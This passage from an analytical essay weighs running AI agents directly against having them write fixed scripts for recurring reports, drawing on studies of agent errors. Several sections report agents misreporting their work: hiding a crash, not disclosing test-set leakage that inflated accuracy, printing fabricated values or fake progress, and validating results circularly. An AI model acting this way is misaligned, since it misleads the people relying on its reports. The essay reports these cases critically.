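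When the model that had written the work reviewed it twice, each time in a new session, it found 42.7% of the 150 errors. Replacing one of these reviews with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. The errors found by the two models overlapped less than those found by two sessions of the same model, so a second model does help find different errors.

But GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone, and a review by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than one by the original model. A firm that picks a cheap model for the second review only because it comes from another company may gain little. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors, though newer models would probably do better.

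Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a review closer to the firm's problem. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 numerical claims from the AI-written papers, together with the most similar results from the agents' files, and asked whether those results supported each claim. It recognised 95% of the supported claims but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them real numbers attached to the wrong result.

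The researchers also wrote a program that used no language model and compared the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. It accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported claims, but it confirmed only half of the supported ones in the sample. Among claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, the program and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were supported. Using both would settle many claims and leave the rest for a person to examine. Most of the claims the program could not confirm were supported, so a failed check is a reason to examine a claim but does not prove an error.

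To check the revenue report, the reviewer needs the orders file and the log as well as the final message. A model that sees only "March revenue was 470 dollars" cannot tell whether the figure is correct, and neither can the employee. With the file, the model can look for the row with the blank region, although it may also drop that row by grouping the data in the same way.

### Fewer failures, fewer warnings

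As agents improve, each user has fewer chances to learn that they sometimes fail. Suppose 1,000 firms each produce one report a month, and their employees notice the errors in a quarter of the wrong reports.

| Failure rate | Wrong reports in a year | Firms with no wrong report | Firms that notice at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | 282 | 262 |
| 1% | 120 | 886 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 988 | 3 |

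The lower failure rate is clearly better, since it leads to far fewer wrong reports. But at a rate of 1%, 970 firms would finish the year without noticing a problem, even though at least 84 of them would have received a wrong report. If one of these firms recommended the agent to another, the recommendation would be sincere, but it would be weak evidence about the failure rate. Even if a firm had confirmed that all 12 of its reports were right, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would still be 22%.

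The table also assumes that employees notice a quarter of errors at every failure rate. The screening experiments suggest they would notice a smaller share as errors became rarer, and a firm that stopped checking would notice none. The agent's provider handles far more runs than any one customer, but it usually has no correct totals to check them against.

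## The argument for having the model write a script

Readers, votes and second models all miss some wrong totals. With a fixed script, the firm can check the procedure before it produces any results. The argument for using one has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The task recurs.
2. An agent that does the whole task afresh can fail differently each time.
3. A fixed script repeats one procedure.
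4. A person can inspect and test one procedure more cheaply than every result.
5. Models can write an adequate script for the task.
6. Therefore the model should write the script, and the firm should run the script instead of the agent.

Ronacher set out most of this argument in July 2025. He names cost, speed and reliability as problems with handing routine work to a model. If a machine will repeat a job a thousand times, he sees a very strong case for always using code. A model that works out each answer itself might get it right, particularly on small jobs, but somebody then has to check the answer, which can take almost as long as doing the job.

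### How Ronacher converted his blog

Ronacher's main example is converting his own blog posts from reStructuredText, a format for marking up headings, links and footnotes in plain text, to Markdown, a more common format. He put the job off for a long time, partly because he didn't trust a model to rewrite the posts. He worried that it would reach the limit on how much text it could process partway through and start inventing sentences or slightly changing his wording.

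So he had the model write code that did the conversion:

1. The first script read each post into a syntax tree, which records the structure of a text (which parts are headings, which are links). It turned that tree into a Markdown tree and produced a web page from it.
2. The second script compared the new page with the old one. Some differences were harmless. For example, the software for the two formats displays footnotes differently even when the text is correct. Ronacher asked the model to work out which differences to accept, and the script allowed for them.
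3. The third script analysed the remaining differences across many files, so that the agent could correct the converter and try again.
4. The agent repeated this cycle on ten posts until few differences remained, and then on the whole blog.

After about 30 minutes, Ronacher found the result fairly acceptable. He reviewed the approach, spot-checked the output and had a second model review the code. He writes that, at worst, the conversion introduced minor errors in Markdown syntax. He doesn't give an error count, and one programmer's good experience is little evidence of how often the method works.

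The model's share of the work depended on the number of rounds and the size of the sample. Running the process on 150 posts took about as much effort as running it on 15.

The conversion was easier to check than a revenue report. The second script could test every post automatically by comparing the new page with the old one. For revenue reports, the firm has correct totals only for months that somebody has worked out by hand.

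### Reviewing the formula

Ronacher trusted the process because he could "review the formula, not the calculated result". Suppose a report gives March revenue as 470 dollars. A reviewer with only that figure must open the orders file and redo the sum, but one who has the program can find the line that groups orders by region and check how it handles a blank region. The reviewer doesn't need to check Python's addition, and what they learn about that line still applies when the same program runs on April's orders.

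Researchers had models write calculations for computers to carry out before today's agents existed. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model translate school mathematics problems into short Python programs. The model answered 72.0% of the questions correctly with programs, compared with 65.6% when it reasoned and calculated in words. The team then replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with words. In 16 of the 25 cases the team examined, the model's reasoning was almost identical for the original and altered questions, which suggests that it mostly failed at the arithmetic. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes several related methods, such as Program of Thoughts and Binder, which writes database queries.

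These systems wrote a new program for every question, much as an agent does when the firm runs it directly. The programs did the arithmetic, but *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter will run a wrong program exactly as written. Ronacher argues that the user should also keep the program, which makes it worth someone's time to check it properly.

### Recurring tasks and changing failures

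The first premise clearly holds for the monthly revenue report, and OpenAI's employees also kept asking the company's data agent for the same reports. However, a recurring task rarely stays exactly the same. The shop software may add a column, or the firm may open a third region, and then someone has to revise the script. A script is still worthwhile if such changes are much rarer than reports. For example, if the firm needs four hours to write down its rule and check a script, and 20 minutes to verify one of the agent's totals by hand, it recovers the four hours after 12 reports.

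Ronacher doesn't recommend code for a one-time change. He also concedes that some repeated work is hard to script. An agent that controls a web browser may have to read each page before it can choose which button to click. But if the programmer already knows the pages, the model can write a script that clicks through them.

The earlier sections supply most of the evidence for the second premise, since on the same March file one run can return 560, another 470, and a third a fabricated 615. *A 50-line python function outperformed every frontier LLM*, a post on the research blog of the advertising group WPP, tries to compare the two arrangements directly. The task was to apply made-up rules to a number in a chain of 10 to 100 steps. One rule might be to add 231 and go to rule 100 if the number is divisible by 14, and otherwise to add up its digits and go to rule 31. Five models, including Claude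 Opus 4.6, got 52.9% of the answers right without tools and 62.7% with them, while a fixed Python function got 100%. The function took about a tenth of a second, and the models took from 25 seconds to more than a minute.

This comparison favors the function. WPP computed the correct answers with deterministic code, apparently the same function, so the function could hardly have scored below 100%. The prompt also presented the agents' Python tool as a way to evaluate one-line expressions. The agents therefore tended to work through the chain step by step, and their accuracy fell as the chains got longer. An agent that wrote a complete program would probably have done much better. The experiment still shows that a model can lose accuracy when it has to carry out a long procedure itself.

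Some agents are consistent enough to cast doubt on the second premise. In Khurana's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely got a question right on one run and wrong on another, but it got more than a quarter of the questions wrong every time. If an agent always makes the same choice, it is in effect following a fixed procedure, though one that nobody has read.

### What a script needs in order to repeat itself

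The third premise is that a script repeats one procedure. Saving the code isn't enough to ensure this, because the output can also depend on things outside the code.

| What has to stay the same | How it could change the output | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | A database may return rows in a different order, and adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digit | Sort the rows by every column first |
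| Ties | Two orders of 200 dollars could each be the month's "largest order" | Name the one with the lower order number |
| Random draws | A script that picks ten orders for a spot check picks different ones next time | Set the seed |
| Library versions | A new version may treat blanks, dates or rounding differently | Record the exact version of Python and every library, and install those |
| Clock | "Last month" changes at midnight, and midnight depends on the time zone | Pass in the month as an input and state the time zone |
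| Input | The shop software may export different rows tomorrow | Save a copy of the export and calculate from the copy |

In a follow-up essay, *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, Ronacher (2025) notes that command-line programs sometimes depend on the platform and version, so agents often fail when they first use one. He also describes an agent that spent about 45 seconds finding out why a small program crashed. He then asked it to save its commands as a script, which finished in under five seconds when a new session ran it. But the model still wrote the summary in both sessions, and it traced the crash to line 19 the first time and line 18 the second.

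For the revenue report, a model might turn the firm's three-part rule into this script:

```python
import csv, sys
from decimal import Decimal

COLUMNS = ["order", "date", "type", "region", "amount"]

def revenue(rows, month):
    unique = {tuple(row[c] for c in COLUMNS) for row in rows}
    chosen = sorted(r for r in unique if r[1].startswith(month))
    if not chosen:
        raise ValueError("no orders for " + month)
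    totals = {"North": Decimal(0), "South": Decimal(0),
              "unassigned": Decimal(0)}
    for order, date, kind, region, amount in chosen:
        totals[region or "unassigned"] += Decimal(amount)
    totals["firm"] = sum(totals.values())
    return totals

if __name__ == "__main__":
    path, month = sys.argv[1:]
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for name, total in revenue(csv.DictReader(f), month).items():
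            print(name, total)
```

The script keeps one copy of each row, selects the month, and adds each amount to its region or to the "unassigned" line. It uses `Decimal` to store dollars and cents exactly. It takes the month as an input, written as 2026-03, and does not read the system clock. It uses only Python's standard library, so the Python version is the only one to record. The call to `sorted` fixes the row order, because Python can otherwise list a set of text records in a different order each time a program starts, which would matter if someone later added a step that depended on the order.

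Three tests go with it:

```python
MARCH = [dict(zip(COLUMNS, line.split(","))) for line in """\
1001,2026-03-03,sale,North,120
1002,2026-03-05,sale,South,200
1002,2026-03-05,sale,South,200
1003,2026-03-09,sale,,90
1004,2026-03-14,sale,North,150
0987,2026-03-17,refund,South,-60
1005,2026-03-22,sale,South,110
1004,2026-03-28,refund,North,-50""".splitlines()]

def test_known_month():
    result = revenue(MARCH, "2026-03")
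    assert list(result.values()) == [220, 250, 90, 560]

def test_row_order():
    assert revenue(MARCH[::-1], "2026-03") == revenue(MARCH, "2026-03")

def test_empty_export():
    try:
        revenue([], "2026-03")
    except ValueError:
        return
    assert False, "an empty export must not produce a total"
```

The first test compares the totals with those the firm worked out by hand, so it fails if the code drops the blank region or counts the duplicate. The second reverses the rows and checks that the result stays the same. The third checks that the script stops if the export is empty. If the file doesn't open, Python stops with an error message, and nothing in the script could produce an invented figure such as 615.

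An agent could detect problems that nobody planned for, such as an export in a new currency, whereas the script detects only those that its code checks for or that make it crash. If April's file contains a region called "West", the script stops because `totals` has no entry for it. But if the amounts switch to euros, the script adds them up and prints the result as usual.

### Ten scattered errors or a thousand together

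A script that repeats a correct procedure will also repeat a wrong one. This is the most serious objection to the third premise, and a simple model shows what it involves. Suppose that over 1,000 reports an agent gets each one wrong with an independent probability of 1%. The alternative is a script with a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every report wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is

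1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for the agent, and 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 for the script.

| Over 1,000 reports | Agent | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is wrong | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all are wrong | practically zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the number wrong | 3.1 | 99.5 |

The script is therefore no more accurate on average, but a fault in it is much easier for the firm to deal with.

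If a fault in the script affects every report, an employee will find it by recalculating any one of them by hand. Even 30 such checks of the agent's reports would probably find nothing. If the employee checks the script's first report before it goes out, the fault may never affect a decision.

To correct a fault in the script, an employee changes the code and adds a test that fails if the fault returns. When the employee finds one of the agent's errors, they can correct that figure, but they still won't know which other reports are wrong, and the agent may make the same error next month.

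If the firm has saved its exports, it can also recompute every report. At a tenth of a second each, 1,000 reports take less than two minutes. Rerunning the agent on all 1,000 files would produce about ten new errors, mostly in different reports. An employee could check the 20 or so reports that differ between the two runs, but this would miss errors that recur on the same file, as many of an agent's errors do.

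A faulty script is worse than the agent when nobody can correct the error before it does harm. One firm would take 83 years to produce 1,000 monthly reports, but a chain with 1,000 shops might produce that many in a morning and use them to pay its managers' bonuses that afternoon. The faulty script would make every manager's bonus wrong, while the agent would get about ten wrong.

A script is also worse when the damage grows faster than the number of errors. An insurer can absorb ten wrong payments but might not survive a thousand. If the damage is proportional to the square of the number of wrong reports, its expected value is about 110 units for the agent (the variance of 9.9 plus the squared mean of 100) and 10,000 for the script (1% of a million). A script's errors also tend to be in the same direction. If a script drops 90 dollars of revenue every month because the region is blank, the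 year's total is 1,080 dollars too low, whereas an agent's occasional errors may partly cancel out.

A firm should strongly prefer the script if it needs every report to be right, for instance because an auditor rejects the whole set after one error, or if it will check at least one report before using the rest. This comparison leaves out script faults that affect only some reports, which one check can easily miss.

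### Checking a procedure

The fourth premise matters because checking can change the two 1% figures. Suppose the firm has ten hours for checking, enough to recalculate 30 reports at 20 minutes each. Checking 30 of the agent's 1,000 reports would find 0.3 errors on average and leave 9.7. If the firm instead used the ten hours to check the script and removed four-fifths of the possible faults, the expected number of wrong reports would fall from ten to two.

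But many of the people who need a revenue report can't read Python, and those who can may overlook a mistake, especially in a program much longer than this one. An employee who can't read code can still test the script by working out a month's total by hand and comparing it with the script's result. They can also check a plain-language description of the procedure, though this only helps if the description matches the code.

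Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, developed a test of that match called AIRepr. One model, the analyst, answers a question about data and provides its code along with a workflow, which describes the steps of the analysis in words. A second model, the inspector, writes its own code from the workflow and a little context, such as the names of the data files. If the two programs give the same result, the workflow counts as reproducible. This means that the description is complete enough for someone else to carry out the same analysis, which is a different property from determinism.

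The team tested five models on 1,032 questions from three sets. The table shows how often the analysts' answers were correct when a basic prompt asked them to think step by step. In each cell, the first figure is for reproducible workflows and the second is for the others, leaving out code that didn't run.

| Analyst | DiscoveryBench (239 questions) | QRData (393) | StatQA (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
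| Llama 3.3 | 61% / 27% | 69% / 52% | 81% / 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 42% / 21% | 64% / 57% | 85% / 72% |
| GPT-4o | 39% / 23% | 59% / 49% | 84% / 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% / 31% | 59% / 58% | 90% / 86% |
| o3-mini | 37% / 36% | 58% / 66% | 81% / 79% |

Reproducible workflows were more accurate in 14 of the 15 comparisons, all except o3-mini on QRData. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reproducibility itself improves accuracy. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the correlation, because an easy question makes both a clear workflow and a right answer more likely.

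They also tested whether raising reproducibility would also raise accuracy. In one method, the analyst redid its work whenever the inspector couldn't reproduce it. This increased the share of reproducible workflows by about 12 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the analyses that the models redid, accuracy rose by about 4 points, a significant gain. However, redoing the work also gave the model a second attempt at the question, which might have helped even without feedback about reproducibility.

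A reproducible analysis can still be wrong. With this method, o3-mini produced reproducible workflows for 72% of the DiscoveryBench questions, compared with 67% for the human experts. More than 60% of those reproducible o3-mini analyses were wrong according to the benchmark's answers. Some may have been defensible, since the benchmark accepts only one answer to questions that can be open-ended. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst and the inspector can make the same error, and they intend for a person to review the workflow afterwards.

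The firm could test its specification, the three-part rule for what the script must compute, by giving it to a second model that hasn't seen the script and having that model write its own program. The firm would then run both programs on old exports. If the totals differ, one program has a fault or the rule leaves a choice open. If they match, an employee could concentrate on whether the rule is what the firm wants.

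### Can a model write an adequate script?

A model that drops the blank region when it runs directly may also write a script that drops it. The models in Cui and Alexander's experiment wrote scripts too, and their results differed widely. This is a fair objection to the fifth premise, but the model has to get the script right only once, rather than every time it produces a report, and a person can test the script before using it.

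Suppose a model handles the task correctly 70% of the time. If it produces 12 monthly reports, the chance that all are right is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. If it makes three independent attempts at a script, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. This helps the firm only if its tests can distinguish a right script from a wrong one. The three tests above would reject many wrong scripts, but probably not all.

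It must also be possible to specify the method in advance. The models in the AIRepr experiment answered between 23% and 36% of the DiscoveryBench questions correctly. Many of those questions require the analyst to explore the data and choose a suitable method, and saving a badly chosen method as a script would only preserve it. The revenue rule is much simpler because the firm has already made the three decisions that the model has to express in code.

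Newer models also tend to do better on this sort of work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) tested models on tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

### Will better models make scripts unnecessary?

If agents become reliable enough, the firm could avoid writing and maintaining a script. Recent progress makes this plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that analyses scientific data, makes plots and updates customer records by operating a computer. The model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor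 Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects, including data analysis, that agents complete to the standard of a paid professional. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent's share rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months.

The best agents still fall short of professional standards on many tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes 100 accounting tasks that involve spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software. The three leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2, score between 70% and 72% on these tasks, give or take about five points.

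Epoch AI's tests are closer to ordinary office work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

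One failure in the October round resembles the errors in the revenue example. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that work. Being right most of the time may be good enough for charts, since a person can often spot a bad one at a glance, but it isn't good enough for revenue totals that nobody recalculates.

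These scores come from tasks that are longer and harder than a simple revenue report, and a model can miss one criterion while getting every number right, so they don't measure the error rate for such a report. A leading agent with the firm's rule in its prompt may already get the report right far more than 99% of the time, so the argument for a script has to hold for very good agents too.

Better models also write better scripts. Suppose both 1% rates in the earlier comparison fall to 0.1%. Over 1,000 reports, the agent has a 37% chance of making no errors, and the script has a 99.9% chance. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, but a fault in the script is still easier to find and correct than the agent's errors.

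A very reliable agent would reduce the time spent on checking. If the firm trusted the agent enough to verify only one report in ten, checking would take an average of two minutes per report instead of 20. The firm would then need 120 reports, or ten years of monthly figures, to recover the four hours spent on the script. For a report needed only five or six times, running a good agent directly and checking each total may well be sensible, although better models should also shorten the time needed for the script.

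The firm would need evidence to justify that trust, and the evidence would apply to only one model. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 correct runs. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November, and a firm that switched to the newer model would have to start counting again. The three tests for its script remain valid whichever model wrote the code.

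## How a fixed script can be wrong on every run

A fixed script can return the same wrong figure every month, as can a model that always gives the same answer. The code may apply a wrong rule, lock in a choice that nobody meant to make, contain an invented value, or follow a rule that no longer fits the data.

### Four faults in the revenue script

The firm's script selects March's orders by checking that the date starts with "2026-03". A model could just as easily have written `"2026-03-01" < date < "2026-03-31"`. Because `<` excludes the boundary dates, the script would then drop every order from the first and last day of the month. The eight test orders run from 3 to 28 March, so the script would still return 560 and pass all three tests. If the firm sells about the same amount every day, each monthly total would be 6% to 7% too low.

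The firm's rule can also be wrong, in which case code that follows it exactly gives a wrong result. Suppose the firm had refunded order 1004 in two payments of 25 dollars on 28 March. The two refund rows would be identical, and the rule counts identical rows once, so the script would report 585 dollars instead of 560. Comparing the code with the rule would not reveal the error.

When the firm's rule leaves an analytical choice open, the model makes that choice when it writes the script, and every later report repeats it. If the firm never decided which month a refund belongs to, the model might move refunds back to the month of the order, which makes March 620. That total is defensible, but nobody at the firm chose it. Running the agent directly might have produced 560 one day and 620 the next, and the difference would have alerted someone. Cui and Alexander's repeated analyses formed clusters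 of estimates, and a saved script would reproduce only one of them.

One remedy is to save the alternatives as well. *Code availability is not enough* (2026) describes a system in which a researcher writes an analysis as a structured plan and lists the alternatives to each decision. A model then writes a separate script for every combination. Until the firm decides which figure it wants, it could run three scripts that output 560, 620 and 670 (sales before refunds).

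An invented value can enter through code that is meant to prevent crashes:

```python
try:
    totals = revenue(load(path), month)
except Exception:
    totals = DEFAULT_TOTALS   # keeps the report running
```

If the defaults add up to 643, the firm gets a report of 643 dollars whenever the file doesn't open. The same happens if the export is empty or contains an unknown region, because `except Exception` catches those errors too. The three tests still pass because they call `revenue` directly and never run these lines.

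The last fault can appear in a script that was correct when the firm checked it. Suppose the shop software starts to export refunds as positive amounts, marked only in the "type" column. The firm's script reads that column but doesn't use it in the calculation. On March's orders it would add the two refunds instead of subtracting them and report 780.

### 27 analyses of an eye-clinic dataset

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found several such faults in code for a medical analysis. They used public data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on treatment for a retinal disease. The abstract gives the sample as 7,802 patients, but the methods section gives it as 7,802 eyes. A published study had already analysed the data and released its code, so the team could compare each result with a reference.

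The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team used in three modes. Chat is a conversation in which the model can't run scripts by itself. Code writes files and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. There were also three prompts:

- Prompt A asked for research questions that the data could answer.
- Prompt B gave the aims of the analysis and asked the agent to write a statistical plan and carry it out.
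- Prompt C supplied a plan and asked the agent to carry it out.

Each combination had three separate runs, 27 in total. All nine runs with prompt A produced questions, and 17 of the 18 runs with the other prompts completed an analysis.

One outcome was how long an eye took to reach a score of 70 letters on a vision chart. The main result was a hazard ratio, which compares how fast an event happens in two groups at any given time. The reference value was 1.434, which means eyes that started with five more letters of vision reached 70 letters at a rate about 43% higher.

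| Runs | Eyes included | Hazard ratio per five letters |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Own plan, Chat | 5,794 in all three | 1.436 in two, one crashed and was rerun |
| Own plan, Code | 5,794 in all three | 1.436 in all three |
| Own plan, Cowork | 5,978 in two, 5,794 in one | 1.427, 1.329, 1.427 |
| Supplied plan, Chat | 5,978 in all three | 1.260, 1.219, about 1.430 |
| Supplied plan, Code | 5,978 in all three | 1.264, 1.436, about 1.430 |
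| Supplied plan, Cowork | 5,978, 5,809, one failed | 1.433, 1.261 |

(Five runs reported 1.075 per single letter, which the table converts by raising it to the fifth power. The paper's text says that every completed run with a supplied plan included 5,978 eyes, but its own table gives 5,809 for one.)

All six Chat and Code runs in which the model wrote its own plan lost the same 184 eyes, about 3% of the total, because their code used a strict inequality where the reference included the boundary. One Cowork run lost them too. One of the six Chat and Code runs crashed. In the other five, the hazard ratio was almost identical to the reference, and the median time to reach 70 letters was about two years in every completed run. A reader who compared only those figures would have missed the error.

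When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the study in separate sessions without the data, it gave the correct published figure, 5,978. Its code still produced 5,794, and the model used that number in its summaries.

A good plan did not predict correct code, and two of the best plans led to the worst results. One plan treated vision as a number, in steps of five letters, but the script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The agent fixed this and reported the new result without mentioning the crash. The other plan excluded the number of injections, but the code included it, which lowered the hazard ratio to 1.329. The least specific of the nine plans led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

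Supplying a plan largely solved the boundary problem. The plan also called for leaving out the number of injections and gave the reason, but according to Wu and colleagues, every run that split the follow-up into time intervals, as the plan required, included it anyway. Four of the eight completed runs had ratios between 1.219 and 1.264, well below the reference, while the other four were close to it.

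One of these runs made the analysis look better than it was. Its Python code split the follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of the reference's 35,949. This raised the concordance, the share of comparable pairs in which the model correctly predicts whose event comes first, from 0.749 to 0.867. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect predictions 1, so a user would probably have welcomed the higher figure. The run also reversed another result, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. The output described this as paradoxical, but the run included no check for a mistake.

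The sample is small, with one pre-cleaned dataset, one model and three runs per combination, and newer models may make fewer errors. The reference analysis assumes that hazard ratios stay constant over time, which was not true of several important variables, and it does not account for the correlation between a patient's two eyes. A run that matched it exactly would have repeated both flaws. None of the original runs tested whether the hazard ratios were constant, although 17 of 18 later runs did when the team's instructions required it.

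Although these were agent runs, each completed analysis came from code that someone could have saved and rerun. The seven scripts that lost 184 eyes would have lost the same ones every time.

### Test data that leak into training

A script that makes predictions can also produce inflated scores. Suppose the firm wants to know which orders customers are likely to return. Its script trains a predictive model on 80% of past orders and tests it on the other 20%. The test is fair only if the training data contain no information about the test orders that would be unavailable when making a real prediction. If they do contain such information, the score can be inflated, a problem researchers call data leakage.

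The duplicate in rows 2 and 3 shows how this raises accuracy. If the script splits the rows before it removes duplicates, one copy of an order may go into the training data and the other into the test. Suppose this happens to 20% of the test orders. The model has memorised those and gets them all right, but gets only 70% of the others right. The script then reports an accuracy of

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

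The model will be right 70% of the time on next month's orders, which it has never seen. Correcting the script would lower the reported accuracy by six points, so a developer or agent that keeps the highest-scoring version would keep the faulty one.

Agents often make mistakes of this kind. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) presents two AI-written summaries of an October study of 220 data-science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or an unsuitable test of the model, even when a stronger model or more elaborate software produced them. Neither summary gives the exact share. Reported accuracy also tended to be higher for solutions with leakage. *DSAEval* (2026), which tested agents on a wide range of data-science problems, classified 35.3% of failures as methodological or statistical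 and another 19.5% as faults in training, testing or the choice of measure.

In one example from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent added 80 samples to its training data, 8 of which were altered copies of records from its test set. Accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, and the agent chose the new version without mentioning the overlap in its report. The leak may not explain the whole gain, but it meant the gain was no longer evidence that the model would do better on new data. When the same agent had to trace where its evidence came from, it found the 8 samples, disclosed them and kept the earlier version.

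Duplicates are an obvious form of leakage, but near-copies have the same effect. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose left eye is in the training data and right eye in the test data. A variable can also leak if it records something that happened after the time of prediction. The firm's "refund date", for example, would predict returns perfectly but be blank for every new order. In *LeakBench* (2026), a test on hospital data, all the configurations of four locally run language models used such variables. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds of leakage on eight datasets and found that scores were inflated most, and most consistently, when a script used the test rows or their answers directly.

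The choice of model and the instructions can make a large difference. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents made predictions about overlapping 20-day periods. Testing on randomly chosen periods therefore left near-copies of the test periods in the training data, and 26 of the 28 runs that tested this way reported a score more than 0.2 above the one they achieved. Claude Sonnet made this mistake in 18 of its 35 runs on the relevant tasks, Opus in 5 and Fable in none. When the prompt prescribed a test that kept a gap between training and test periods, no run overstated its score by more than 0.049.

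Human researchers make the same mistakes. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan found documented leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. A model that learned to write analysis code from published examples may have learned some of these mistakes.

### Default and simulated values in generated code

Model-written code can output made-up values as if they came from real data. A user of Google's developer forum described examples in *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad*. One script printed a message that it had scanned 2,785 image files in about 40 minutes, but the depths it wrote to the results file were hard-coded. Others used timers to print made-up progress percentages. This is one person's complaint about Gemini models, so it shows at most that models can write such code.

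Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) lists fake inputs among the mistakes agents make when an app has to call an outside service. It suggests that an agent may favour code that visibly changes the screen over code that works. *POSEIDON* (2026), which turns scientific software into training tasks for agents, tells its reviewers to flag code that replaces required real inputs with fabricated or synthetic data, but allows synthetic data when the task asks for a simulation. Reviewers must also flag code that silently drops rows the task needs, for example by reading only the first 1,000.

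Code can also run without errors while using real data that is wrong for the task. Haptic Paper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a small test by the programmer Jamie Twiss, who asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that referred to a column that didn't exist. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks. Twiss argued that coding assistants increasingly produced code that ran but was subtly wrong, rather than code that obviously crashed. The test is too small to establish a trend, and the models tested are almost a year old.

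None of these sources measures how often a model writes such code. The firm can easily test its own script for this problem by giving the script the name of a file that doesn't exist. A correct script stops, but the one with `DEFAULT_TOTALS` reports 643.

### Tests written by the same model

If the model writes both the script and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. For example, if the model overlooks that rows without a region count towards the firm's total, its code returns 470 and its test checks for 470. The model might also run its code and copy the output into the test as the expected answer. That test would show whether a later edit changed the result, but not whether the result was right in the first place.

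A model also tends to test only the cases it thought of when it wrote the code. If it used a strict inequality, it probably overlooked orders on 31 March, so its test data are unlikely to include one. A test with made-up orders will not show what happens when the real file is missing.

Fei and colleagues found circular validation in 552 of their 800 research runs (69%). In one example, an agent generated synthetic data that revealed the answer, then took its success on those data as confirmation that its method worked. In Rosidi (2026), *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, ChatGPT reviewed its own analysis and corrected a row count but approved two wrong conclusions. Both sources concern whole analyses rather than tests for a script, but a test written by the author of the code has the same weakness.

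Another model checking the analysis can also miss errors, even with a complete record. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers planted incorrect claims in analyses and asked models to find them. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some because the evidence in the record was scattered across separate experiments.

Telling a model what to test should help, since Wu and colleagues' agent could run the statistical checks once asked. For the revenue script, an employee could choose the test cases and work out the expected totals by hand, so that the model writes only the test code.

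### When the data change

The firm can check its script thoroughly in March and receive a different kind of file in June. A change is loud if it makes the script stop, and silent if the script runs and prints a wrong total. Applied to the eight March orders, several plausible changes would have these effects on the firm's script:

| Change in the export | Effect on the script | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|
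| The "amount" column becomes "net_amount" | stops, because the column is missing | none |
| "North" becomes "N" | stops, because the region is unknown | none |
| All dates change to the form 03/03/2026 | stops, because it finds no orders for the month | none |
| Amounts are in cents | runs | 56,000 |
| Refunds are positive | runs | 780 |
| A cancelled order of 150 dollars stays in the file | runs and counts it | 710 |

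Whether a change in the data stops a script depends largely on the code. The firm's script stops at "N", as it would at "West", but a script that groups by whatever it finds in the region column would run and print an extra line. If only half of the North orders used the new code, North's total would omit those orders and look like the result of a bad month.

New columns can also cause errors. If the export starts to list each product in an order on its own row, with the product's name in a new column, two products in the same order with the same price would have identical entries in the five old columns. The script would drop one as a duplicate.

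### Checks that can catch these faults

There are five main defences, and each of them misses at least one of the faults.

| Fault | Input checks | Reconciliation totals | Known-answer test | Second program | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
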